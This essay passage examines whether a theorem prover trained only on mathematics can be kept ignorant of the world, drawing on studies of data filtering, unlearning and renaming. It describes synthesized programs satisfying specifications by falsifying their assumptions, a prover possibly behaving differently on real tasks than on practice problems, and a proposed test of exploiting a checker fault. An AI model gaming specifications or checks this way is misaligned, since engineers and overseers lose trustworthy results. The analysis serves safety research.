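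The prover has less to go on than the anthropologists, who at least know what food and rain are. Putnam's conclusion is not credible for people's own language, but it is nearly true of a mathematics-only prover with a single specification.

### The octopus on the cable

More recently, computational linguists have had a similar argument about language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a system trained only on form, such as the characters of a text, cannot learn this relation.

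Bender and Koller's best-known example has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the underwater cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in similar conversations. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

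Bender and Koller gave the language model GPT-2 a similar plea for help, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models, however, give sensible advice about bears. Their success undermines the prediction that such systems would fail, but it doesn't show that form is enough, because these models learn from an enormous record of what people have said about the world, and often from images too. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if language models can refer to things at all, they can only because human practice has left traces in language. A specification with no familiar words contains far fewer of these traces.

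The strongest evidence against Bender and Koller concerns another of their thought experiments. They imagined a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. They thought it absurd to expect such a system to answer questions about the pictures. But the text and the photographs share some structure, since in both, cats are more like dogs than like aeroplanes. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested 33 vision models and 27 language models. They found that for many sets of categories, though not all, similarities of this kind were enough to match categories of images with their descriptions.

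In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) made the matching much more reliable. They tried to align 21 pairs of vision and text models five times each, without any examples of which text belonged to which image. 68 of the 105 attempts failed when they worked on each pair separately, but none failed when they first pooled the models of each kind. The resulting systems were still poor at naming what was in a picture, with an average accuracy of 19.6% on ten standard tests, up from 10.9%.

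Form can reveal what words refer to if the learner has something similar to compare it with, as in the work on whale communication. The photographs serve the same purpose as van Fraassen's North Pole. A system that only proves theorems has only mathematics for comparison, so the example of the even numbers still applies.

In an example closer to a prover's work, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do, and then asked to run one. They take a program's meaning to be how it turns inputs into outputs, which the code alone does not reveal. The processor model in the seL4 proofs does provide this information for the processor's language, because it describes how every instruction changes the registers and memory. A prover with that model could work out what any program in that language does. By Bender and Koller's standard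 it would understand the language, even without any information that processors exist.

The octopus deceives A, perhaps for a long time, without knowing what a coconut is. It can do this because it has listened to many of her conversations and knows which replies she accepts. A prover that receives only specifications and a checker's verdicts has no such record of the people it works for.

### Programs that break their own assumptions

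Bender and Koller say that A "does all the work in attributing meaning" to the octopus's replies. The engineers who use a prover's output do similar work. They know which variable stands for the brake, and they connect the program to a real brake. The program then has real effects, whether or not the prover knew what the symbols meant. These effects can be harmful, as engineers have found in reactive synthesis.

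Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that keeps responding to its surroundings. The specification usually has the form A ⇒ G, meaning that if the surroundings satisfy the assumption A, then the program achieves the goal G. This implication is also true whenever A is false, so a program can satisfy its specification by making A false.

Suppose engineers want a program that answers requests for data in one row of a memory chip. The program has to activate the row to read it, but very frequent activation can disturb the neighbouring rows. The engineers therefore assume a limit of three activations between refreshes. (Real limits are much higher.) Without the names, the specification is as follows:

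- A counter c starts at 0.
- At each step the program does either *a*, which adds 1 to c, or *r*, which sets c back to 0.
- A: c never exceeds 3.
- G: every request gets the right answer.

The engineers want a program that does *a* up to three times, answering requests as it goes, and then does *r*. But a simpler program does *a* forever and ignores the requests. Its counter c reaches 4 at the fourth step, which makes A false. A ⇒ G is then true however many requests go unanswered, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. A prover can find this program without knowing that c counts anything in a chip. When the engineers run it on a real chip, it keeps activating the same row, which may change the data in adjacent rows.

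This case is easy to repair because the program alone determines c. The engineers can make the limit part of the goal and require the program to satisfy both A and G. They cannot do that when the assumption is about something the program influences but does not control. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze three cells wide and two cells high, where walls allow a robot to change rows only in the middle column. The program controls one robot, which must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The other robot could make this impossible by stopping in the middle, so the engineers assume that it keeps returning to the other two corners.

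A sensible program would wait for the other robot to pass and then cross. But once the other robot has gone to the upper row, the program generated by the synthesis tool slugs moves its own robot into the lower left corner and leaves it there forever. The other robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied, even though the program's robot has never visited the upper left. If the other robot is slow to start, the program blocks the middle passage instead. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce solutions like these.

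Their remedy is to require that, at every point, the program leave its surroundings some way to do what the engineers assumed they would keep doing. Parking in the corner for ever violates this condition. Adding another goal of the usual kind would not have the same effect, because such goals describe what happens in a single run, while this condition concerns which other runs remain possible. Majumdar and colleagues found an algorithm for finding such programs whose running time grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as that of the usual method. They also discuss alternatives, such as a method that first looks for a program that guarantees both A and G, and accepts a weaker guarantee only if there is none.

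A solver can fail in this way even without information about the world, as slugs does with no information about robots. But the harm it can do is limited, because it has no goal beyond the specification. The memory program breaks the limit on activations, but its specification doesn't describe what happens to the neighbouring row afterwards. A prover working only from that specification could not choose which data to change.

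### Information, structure and beliefs

The memory example involves three things that are easy to run together when someone asks whether a prover "knows" about the world.

A specification can carry information about the world even if nobody reads it. If chips that tolerate more activations get specifications with higher limits, then a limit of 3 is evidence about the chip. Newman's and Putnam's arguments don't refute this, because they concern what a reader can learn without some independent link to the world.

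Knowledge can also mean structure that a solver can exploit. The rule that *a* adds 1 to c is enough for a prover to find a program that breaks the limit. The prover does not need the meaning of c, because the engineers supply the chip.

To corrupt someone's data on purpose, a prover would need beliefs about the world that can guide a plan. It would have to represent the data as something that exists outside the text and that its programs can change. It would also need some idea of which changes serve its goals.

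P3 requires beliefs of this last kind. If "world knowledge" meant only information, P3 would be true of almost any specification of a real system, but P4, the premise that this knowledge weakens the case for ignorance, would not follow. Most reasons for keeping a prover ignorant concern plans, such as manipulating people, behaving differently during a test or attacking the hardware. A prover cannot base a plan on information it cannot connect with anything. Exploitable structure can still make an ignorant prover's output dangerous, which is a reason to write better specifications, but it is not evidence that the prover has learned something about the world.

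The beliefs do not have to be rich, however. Newman's way out for Russell required direct knowledge of only one relation, and a prover might directly know the order of its own outputs and inputs. If it noticed that certain outputs led to certain inputs, it could plan around that pattern without knowing what lay behind it, much as the octopus could with A. A prover that could time its own steps might also find that they fit the processor model in a specification, and conclude that the model describes the machine it runs on. Whether P3 holds in the sense that matters therefore depends on whether the prover can compare the specification with anything outside it.

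## Evidence from models trained without some kinds of knowledge

The closest evidence on what a system without knowledge of the world can do with a description of it comes from language models. Researchers have left a subject out of a model's training text, or tried to remove the model's knowledge of it after training, and then supplied information about it in the input. None of these experiments tests a prover trained only on mathematics with a real specification, but they show how well such gaps in knowledge last and how little text it can take to fill them.

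### Biology left out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from the training data would make a model durably ignorant of it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a long list. The stricter of two filters removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The milder one let a classifier readmit some documents in the final stage.

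The models then took a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can beat chance on the usual version without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which a model rates each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge was no worse.

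Further training did little to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtering remained effective for 10,000 steps, whereas earlier methods, which suppress knowledge in a finished model, had typically failed within a few hundred.

Putting the information in the prompt was far more effective. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the right abstract, even though 305 million tokens of training had not overcome the filtered models' ignorance.

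However, that paragraph contained the answer, so any non-expert who read it should have found the question trivial. The filtered models also knew English and plenty of ordinary biology. The result therefore supports only the modest part of P3, that a system can use what a description states. It doesn't show that the models could infer anything the abstract left out.

O'Brien and colleagues stopped a model from using the abstract by applying circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject, but further fine-tuning undid the effect. A prover's developers could not use this defence on the specification itself, because the prover has to reason about the specification to prove anything.

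Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had already predicted the problem with prompts in *UnUnlearning*. They imagine a model that has forgotten tigers but still knows about cats, size and stripes. If someone tells it that a tiger is a big, striped cat, it can reason about tigers again. Its developers could prevent this by also removing its knowledge of stripes, but then it would no longer understand zebras. The argument also applies to a model that never read about tigers. The paper reports no experiments, but the filtered models behaved as it predicted.

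A specification similarly describes a braking system using numbers, functions and inequalities, and developers can't remove knowledge of those from a prover. But the model in the example knows what "big" and "striped" refer to, whereas a mathematics-only prover could still interpret the specification as being about even numbers.

The way developers keep a model ignorant of a subject affects whether it can use information about that subject in a prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tests several methods of unlearning, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model, on a small model called Gemma-2B-IT. With one method, the model scored 0.235 out of 1 on questions about the forgotten material, and 0.750 when the prompt included a paragraph based on the answer. With another, it scored only 0.010 even with the paragraph. A modified version of the second method raised that score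 to 0.605 while the model still forgot roughly as much. The original failure therefore came from damage to the model's ability to use the text, and ignorance alone does not stop a model from using information in its prompt.

### Identifying Paris from distances

A specification rarely states an answer as openly as an abstract does, so evidence about what a model can infer from scattered hints is more relevant. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One example put City 50337 at 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, which leaves a circle of possible locations. The distance to a second city narrows these to at most two points, and a third distance usually shows which is correct.

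The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Treutlein and colleagues used 5,045 examples for each, added noise to the distances, and compared the hidden cities only with cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They asked the models what City 50337 was, without letting them write out any reasoning. Averaged over ten models and the five cities, the models answered correctly 56% of the time. They also gave a 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. No training example had mentioned food or named a hidden city.

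In another task, models learned about coins from individual tosses. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, Treutlein and colleagues could tell from the probabilities a model stated which coin it had trained on. Models also wrote definitions of simple functions, such as x + 14, after seeing only inputs and outputs. They did poorly when the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions.

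A mathematics-only prover could probably manage the coin and function tasks, which need no outside knowledge. It could also do the geometry for City 50337, but its answer would be only a point on a sphere, whereas GPT-3.5 could name Paris because it had already learned where Paris was.

GPT-3.5 did much worse when the examples were in the prompt. Given up to 200 of them and no chance to reason in writing, it essentially failed to identify the cities. This is only weak evidence that specifications are safer in a prompt than in training data, because current models can reason at length before they answer, and a short calculation from three distances is enough to locate a city. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in safety-relevant cases, which would be much more complex.

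Later experiments found that models also learn from incidental evidence. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century, and that it then behaved in general as if it lived in that century, although the names didn't state a date. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that consistently chose the risky option during fine-tuning and afterwards described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) recounts that models also learn more from sources that other training data has shown to be reliable. Models can therefore learn something about themselves or about whoever wrote their data, even if nobody states it. But all these models were first trained on a vast amount of human text, including text about the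 19th century and about risk.

### Filtering and more capable models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because models can learn from very small fragments. GPT-2, an early model, picked up basic French from a few French phrases in English documents.

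An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token filtering. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in unrelated subjects.

The networks could still recognise medicine as a subject. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal activity, and it picked out medical words almost as well as it did with an unfiltered model, though it was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the networks distinguish what they have trained on from what they haven't. A prover might likewise detect that a memory controller is unlike its training problems. It could then behave differently on real specifications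 than on practice problems without learning anything about memory, which is the kind of difference that reason 3 is meant to rule out.

Filtering had a much smaller effect on hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Some of its skill may have come from K3, which Moonshot built it on. Much of the rest probably came from better programming skills, since people find flaws in software largely by understanding how it works.

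This fits the finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But even broad domains have unclear boundaries. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two ways of removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The stricter one also removes medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, because articles on those subjects are likely to contain biology. Mathematics also overlaps with other subjects. A textbook exercise about two trains contains a little information about trains, and a collection of probability problems may contain a lot about insurance and disease.

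Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much of a missing skill a model can get from everything else it learns. In some of their experiments, small models learned chess only from games in which neither king was ever in check, meaning under attack. A player in check must deal with the attack at once. At the first check in each new game, these models ranked the player's actual reply first among the legal moves in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with ordinary training.

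The models had evidently learned most of what makes a reply to a check good, but they may not have learned that a reply was required. In a related experiment, a model received games with checks as input but got no training on the replies. It assigned about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check. When training on the replies began, models like this learned the rule with less than 1% of the data a new model needed, not counting a short warm-up.

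To test whether earlier training helped the models learn this rule in particular, Marosi and Antal also taught them a scrambled version, which replaced each correct reply with the move assigned to it by a fixed reshuffling. The two rules were equally hard for a new model, but the experienced models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one.

The same thing happened in a model with 7 billion parameters after Marosi and Antal filtered out 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they put the documents back, it made up half of this difference with 2.1% of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In chess and web text, relearning also took less data as models improved in general.

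*Deep Ignorance* found more durable ignorance than these results show, but its models received far less further training relative to the original. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the original training, whereas Marosi and Antal continued for up to 13%. Filtering delays a skill, sometimes for a long time, and a more capable model needs less data to catch up. For a prover, this matters most if developers add specifications to its training data. A processor model is a set of exact rules, so general skill in mathematics should help a prover learn it, much as ordinary chess helped with checks. Mathematical skill would help far less with learning the habits of car drivers.

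### A model with no text from after 1930

The experiment closest to giving a formal text to a reader with no background uses historical writing. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They showed a series of such models several programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem.

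The historical models solved a few of the programming problems. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that shifts it back by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models with the same design trained on web text did far better, but the historical models improved slowly with size.

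The model talkie wrote a working program with almost no information about the machines that run such programs. This supports the view that a system can use formal structure without knowing what that structure is for. Talkie did have some help from the examples, which included short English explanations of what each function does.

Keeping later knowledge out proved difficult. Old books can have modern introductions, and catalogues can give wrong dates. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie could still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Feedback was another source of leaks. Levine and colleagues used a current AI model to judge talkie's answers during fine-tuning, and a smaller, earlier version wrote in the list format of modern websites after this stage.

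### What present provers learn from

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Although it practised mostly on its own, its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical text. It then trained on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Its roughly 80 million practice problems came from a language model's translations of about a million problems in ordinary language.

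Public code is full of dates, file names, network addresses and comments in English, so AlphaProof was trained on a lot of material about computers, and some about people, before it proved any theorems. Training it only on Mathlib would not have removed all of this material, since Mathlib's files contain their authors' names and explanatory notes.

General-purpose language models, which found many of the most important proofs of 2026, are even further from the proposal. Their developers don't publish complete lists of training data, but the models can discuss processors, traffic law and how companies test AI. Specialised provers with public weights, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, also start from general language models.

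AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, is much closer to a system that only proves theorems. Its language model started from random parameters and learned from 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs, without any human examples. Together with a conventional program that deduces geometric facts, it solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, about as many as an average gold medallist. But its formal language can express only points, lines, circles and the relations between them, so nobody could give it the specification of a memory chip.

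Minimo, a research system that Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, starts with a set of axioms, generates its own conjectures, tries to prove them and learns from the attempts. Given the axioms of arithmetic or logic, it got better at proving textbook theorems that it had not been shown. Those theorems are elementary, though, and Minimo is far from able to verify a processor.

No strong general prover today is ignorant in the sense the proposal requires. The systems that are ignorant either handle a single subject or prove only simple theorems. A strong general prover that is ignorant in this sense may still be possible, since programs have become superhuman at chess and Go from the rules alone. But the rules of those games also define winning, whereas axioms don't determine which theorems are worth proving. Developers of strong provers have so far relied on human mathematics for that.

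### The missing experiment

A direct test of P3 would use a prover like Minimo that is strong enough to handle a real specification. Researchers would train it from random parameters on program-generated problems, with a proof checker as the only source of feedback. They would also train a second prover with the same design on human text, as Levine and colleagues did for talkie, to see how much background knowledge matters.

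One copy of each prover would then work with specifications of real systems, such as a memory controller and a rule for safe following distances, with meaningless labels in place of the English names. Another copy would work with altered specifications of the same length and difficulty, in which, for example, a memory chip might keep its data longer when hot. The altered specifications would serve the same purpose as Marosi and Antal's scrambled chess rule. Both copies would learn to reason about time limits, which is mathematics, so only a difference between them would be evidence of knowledge about the world.

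The mathematics-only prover could not answer questions in English, so the researchers would have to test its predictions. They could show it part of the specification of another real device and let it choose between the true next line and an altered one. A copy that had worked with real DDR4 memory might predict that DDR5 memory needs more frequent refreshing at high temperatures, and the copy with the altered specification might predict the opposite. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses a related measure, the number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of text. Its 7-billion-parameter base model, which learned only from text up to 1913, needs 30% more bits for later text.

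Suppose the copy with real specifications was right 60% of the time on choices between two equally likely options. It would be getting only about 0.03 bits of usable information per choice, and the researchers would need roughly 200 independent choices to distinguish its performance reliably from guessing. Successive lines of one standard tend to follow the same pattern, so the researchers would need specifications of many different devices.

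Correct predictions would still not show that the prover had beliefs it could use in a plan. To test that, researchers could run it on a simulated computer with a deliberate fault that makes a certain pattern of memory use change the checker's verdict from "reject" to "accept". Some copies would be given an accurate specification of the simulated memory, and others an altered one. If the copies with the accurate specification exploited the fault more often, they would have connected the specification with the machine they were running on.

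The researchers would have to run this test with and without a clock that the prover can read, to see whether timing its own steps helps it make that connection. They would also have to compare specifications in the prompt with specifications in the training data, because a prover loses what it read in a prompt when the session ends. If they found no difference, that result would hold only for provers of that size and skill. Marosi and Antal's models learned missing skills more efficiently as they improved, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with stronger provers.

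## Rewriting, splitting and forgetting specifications

Developers can try to reduce what a prover learns from a specification even if they don't know how much that is. They can rewrite the specification, give the prover only part of it, or erase what the prover has learned once the task is done. Each method has drawbacks, and none removes all the information.

### Renaming

Renaming came up in a 2024 discussion under *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a forum post about enhancing human brains. A commenter called Logan argued that an AI that only thinks about mathematics won't take over the world, because it can't deduce from first principles that a world exists. Logan suggested training it on no data at all. A second commenter agreed, and thought that training on both mathematics and programming would be harder to do safely but feasible. This commenter said developers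 would first have to "dehumanize" the code by removing details that could hint at the physical universe, such as variable names. A sceptic replied that people can't keep computers secure even against other people, and expected that anything world-saving would require people to understand the AI's proofs, which takes far more communication than yes-or-no answers.

The second commenter was talking about training data, but developers can treat a specification in the same way. Take the assumption that a memory chip keeps its data if every row gets a refresh within 64 milliseconds and the temperature is at most 85 °C. After renaming, it could read:

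*If p(x) ≤ 64 for every x, and q ≤ 85, then r(x) = s(x) for every x.*

The engineers keep a list that pairs each label with its original name. When the prover returns a proof, a program puts the names back, and the proof checker verifies the result against the original theorem. The rules of logic don't depend on names, so the guarantee is as strong as before. But the prover's own definitions and lemmas (smaller theorems proved along the way) have no original names to restore, so anyone who wants to understand a long proof has to work out what those definitions and lemmas are about.

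Software companies also rename things in their programs to make them harder to copy, so researchers have studied how well the original names can be recovered. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, ran 51 recent Java projects through three tools that replace a project's own names with short, meaningless ones, then asked three language models to recover the originals. The best model, DeepSeek, recovered the exact name 9.86% of the time when it saw a single method, which is a named block of code. This rose to 16.42% when it also saw the surrounding class and the methods directly connected to that method. The names of fields, which hold a program's data, were the easiest to recover. DeepSeek got 32.93% of these right when a search tool fetched related code from the project.

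These figures exclude near misses, such as "getResource" for "getURL". They also depend on clues that a renamed specification might not contain. The tools didn't change the names of outside libraries, so one renamed method still called a library function "canRead", which made the method's original name, "isReadable", easier to guess. Some of the projects may also have been in DeepSeek's training data.

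A reader may recognise what a program is for without recovering any names. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had models summarise programs before and after renaming. GPT-4o, itself one of the models tested, scored the summaries out of 100. On classes with descriptive names, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game with its original names, but without them it only described, line by line, how the program updated a grid. On solutions to programming competitions, GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 73.4 to 70.1. A function that turns a word into a palindrome compares the first letter with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, so its purpose is recognisable whatever the variables are called.

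Formal specifications can be recognised in the same way. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) includes a formula, taken from the verification of a real program, in which the "hgt" of two parts may differ by at most "balancing". Without the names, the formula still requires two whole numbers, one for each of two branches of a structure, to be close in value, and many programmers would guess that it describes a balanced tree. But balanced trees belong to the mathematics of storing data, so a prover that recognised one would learn very little about the world. The constants are a bigger problem, because an engineer who saw 64 and 85 together might well think of memory chips.

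These studies used models trained on large amounts of code with its names intact. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a survey of methods for reconstructing source code, describes recovering function names either by comparing the functions with known ones or by using patterns learned from code. A mathematics-only prover has neither resource. It also loses less from renaming, because the word "row" was already a meaningless label to it.

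For such a prover, renaming mainly removes links between specifications. If "row" appears in fifty specifications, the prover can combine everything they state about rows, so developers should choose new labels for each one. They should also replace the names of theorems and hypotheses. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that meaningful names of this kind helped a model translate formal statements back into the original problems.

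If a prover was trained on human text, developers could go further and use false names, such as naming the parts of a braking system after hormones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes earlier work in which misleading names impaired models' analysis of code more than random ones did. It also found that models tend to keep wrong but plausible names when they reconstruct a program. But a prover misled about a formula's subject may also be worse at proving it.

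Even neutral renaming can make such systems perform worse. Le and colleagues also had models predict the output of programs, which depends only on what the code does. After renaming, accuracy on the competition problems fell from 85.4% to 71.2%.

Provers are also sensitive to wording. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems in equivalent forms. With eight attempts per problem, the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the originals in one half of the collection, but only 71.1% when given a random rewritten version of each. Spreading the eight attempts over eight different versions raised the result to 77.2%. In the other half of the collection, rewriting lowered the result by just 2 percentage points. Most of the rewriting changed more than names, so these figures are only a rough guide to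 the effect of renaming.

Much of this loss probably comes from the models' familiarity with particular names and phrasings. If so, a prover trained on arbitrary labels from the start would avoid that part. Developers can also have the prover read each statement as a diagram of how its parts connect, so that the names play no role. Olejniczak and colleagues note that such systems have so far had trouble with harder problems.

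### Proving the theorem for all values

Renaming leaves the numbers in place, but developers can remove them by replacing each one with a variable and asking for a proof that covers all its values. The rule for safe following distances has six quantities: two speeds, a response time and three limits on acceleration and braking. The prover can try to show that the rule works for any positive values of all six. People can then insert the actual values in a single step, because a statement that is true for all values is true for those.

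The prover then never learns that drivers take about a second to react. Drexler recommends something similar for storing engineering designs, noting that a version with parameters contains less information and usually applies more widely. If regulators choose a lower braking limit for icy roads, the engineers can put it into the same theorem without going back to the prover.

The shape of the formula still shows that two things move along a line, with limits on how quickly their speeds can change. The one behind responds to the one in front after a delay, and it alone has to keep its distance. But a reader couldn't tell whether the delay is a second or a century, or whether the two things are cars or ships.

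The general theorem is false. Suppose the rear car travels at 20 metres per second and the front car at 10. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of half a second, then brakes at b = 8. The front car brakes at only B = 1. From the moment the front car starts to brake, the rear car covers 10.25 metres during the response time and 27.56 metres while braking, or about 37.8 metres in all. The front car needs 50 metres to stop. The formula therefore gives a negative distance, which counts as zero, so the cars may start with no gap. But the rear car is moving faster, so it will hit the front car immediately.

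The formula compares only where the two cars end up, and here they collide before they get there. This can't happen if b is at most B, as in the usual example, where b = 4 and B = 8. In the formula's worst case, the rear car then never slows down faster than the front car while both are braking, so once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both.

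When engineers replace numbers with variables, they may lose relationships between the numbers that the proof depended on, such as one being smaller than another. They can restore that relationship as an assumption, which reveals the comparison to the prover but not the two numbers. Or they can have the prover find a condition under which the theorem holds, then check for themselves that the real values satisfy it, which avoids revealing even the comparison.

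A general theorem can also be true but much harder to prove. A mechanical procedure can settle any statement about whole numbers that uses only addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers, such as 3x + 5y ≤ 64. If the engineers hide the constants, the inequality becomes px + qy ≤ t, which multiplies unknowns by each other, and no procedure can settle every statement that does this. Hiding the constants would therefore turn a routine calculation into a research problem, though a superhuman prover might often solve it anyway.

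Some specifications contain few numbers that could be hidden. A processor model consists mostly of rules for what each instruction does, and a proof about a machine-code program depends on those rules. Hardly any such program would work on every possible processor, so a theorem claiming that it did would almost always be false. Proofs about secure connections likewise express the facts about the attacker as rules for what it can do.

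### Splitting the proof

Zave and Jackson's framework offers another way to withhold facts. Developers can ask the prover to show only that the program meets its interface specification, which describes what the machine does with its inputs and outputs. People then use the domain assumptions to show that meeting the specification satisfies the requirement.

In the reverse thrust example, the prover would receive a program with one input and one output, and would have to show that the output is on exactly when the input is. Facts about the wheels, the runway and the water would stay in the part that people handle, as would drivers' habits in a specification for a car and most other facts about how people behave.

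An interface specification can still reveal something about the world. The software for a self-driving car has to brake whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, so its interface specification includes the formula for that distance, along with the response time and braking limits. The engineers can hide these by splitting the task again. One copy of the prover, which isn't given the formula, shows that the program brakes whenever the gap is below the number that a certain routine returns, whatever that number is. Another copy shows that the routine evaluates the formula correctly, which is plain arithmetic with no mention of braking.

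Splitting hides much less about the computer. If the program is in machine code, the prover's half of the work includes the processor model, which could help the prover reason about the machine it runs on.

The main drawback is that people get no help from the prover with the half of the work that depends on facts about the world. The lack of help matters little when an assumption is false, like the one about wet runways, because the prover couldn't have caught the mistake anyway.

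People would lose much more where the assumptions are true but their consequences are hard to work out. A person can derive the safe distance between two cars in one lane by hand. A junction with several lanes, cyclists and a parked van blocking the view may involve far too many cases for that, and a superhuman prover would be most useful there. People could still check their own proofs with a proof checker and use conventional software to help with the simpler steps, but they would have to find the difficult steps themselves.

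A compromise is to give the world-dependent half to a different copy of the prover, with new labels and without the actual numbers. One copy would then have the processor model and another the rules of the road, and neither could connect the two. Drexler favours building large systems from narrow specialists in this way, but he warns that safe components can form a risky system. The copies must be unable to exchange messages, and people must combine the results.

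Developers also have to decide where to split a theorem. Each split needs an intermediate statement that is strong enough to imply the next one and weak enough to be provable, and finding such statements is often much of the work in a difficult proof. Developers who split a theorem more finely to limit what the prover learns about the world therefore have to do more of the mathematics themselves.

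### Restarting from a saved state

The methods described so far limit what the prover receives, but Drexler also proposes limiting what it retains. Developers would save a copy of the system before its first task and start every later task from that copy, so nothing it learned from one task is available in the next. He considers this natural engineering practice, because a system that always starts from the same state behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

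The invented example about people who count in tens shows how much this can matter. The odds start at 1 to 1,000. Each round constant multiplies them by 20, and each non-round constant by about 0.81. Suppose 1,000 specifications each contain one independent constant, and 200 of the constants are round.

A single copy that works through all 1,000 specifications ends up with odds of about 10¹⁸³ to 1, which is practically certain. If 1,000 fresh copies handle one specification each, the 200 whose specification contains a round constant reach odds of 1 to 50, and the other 800 end up slightly below where they started. Together the copies have received the same evidence, but no single copy has enough of it to support the conclusion that people count in tens.

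Restarting therefore works well against facts spread thinly over many tasks, but it doesn't help with a fact that is explicit in a single specification. A large processor model may contain more facts than a thousand small specifications put together.

Developers also have to keep the saved state unchanged. If they train an improved prover on the first 1,000 specifications, the new saved state may contain anything those specifications revealed. Even if they only choose between finished provers, testing 1,024 versions on real specifications and keeping the best can carry up to 10 bits about those specifications into every later task.

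### Carrying lemmas forward

A prover that forgets each task also loses the lemmas it found along the way. Suppose 1,000 theorems all depend on a lemma that takes ten hours to find, and each theorem then takes one more hour to prove. A copy that remembers the lemma finishes in 1,010 hours. Fresh copies that prove one theorem each need 11,000 hours in total, because each has to find the lemma again. The loss is greater when lemmas build on one another, because a theorem may need a chain of results that no copy could complete within a single task.

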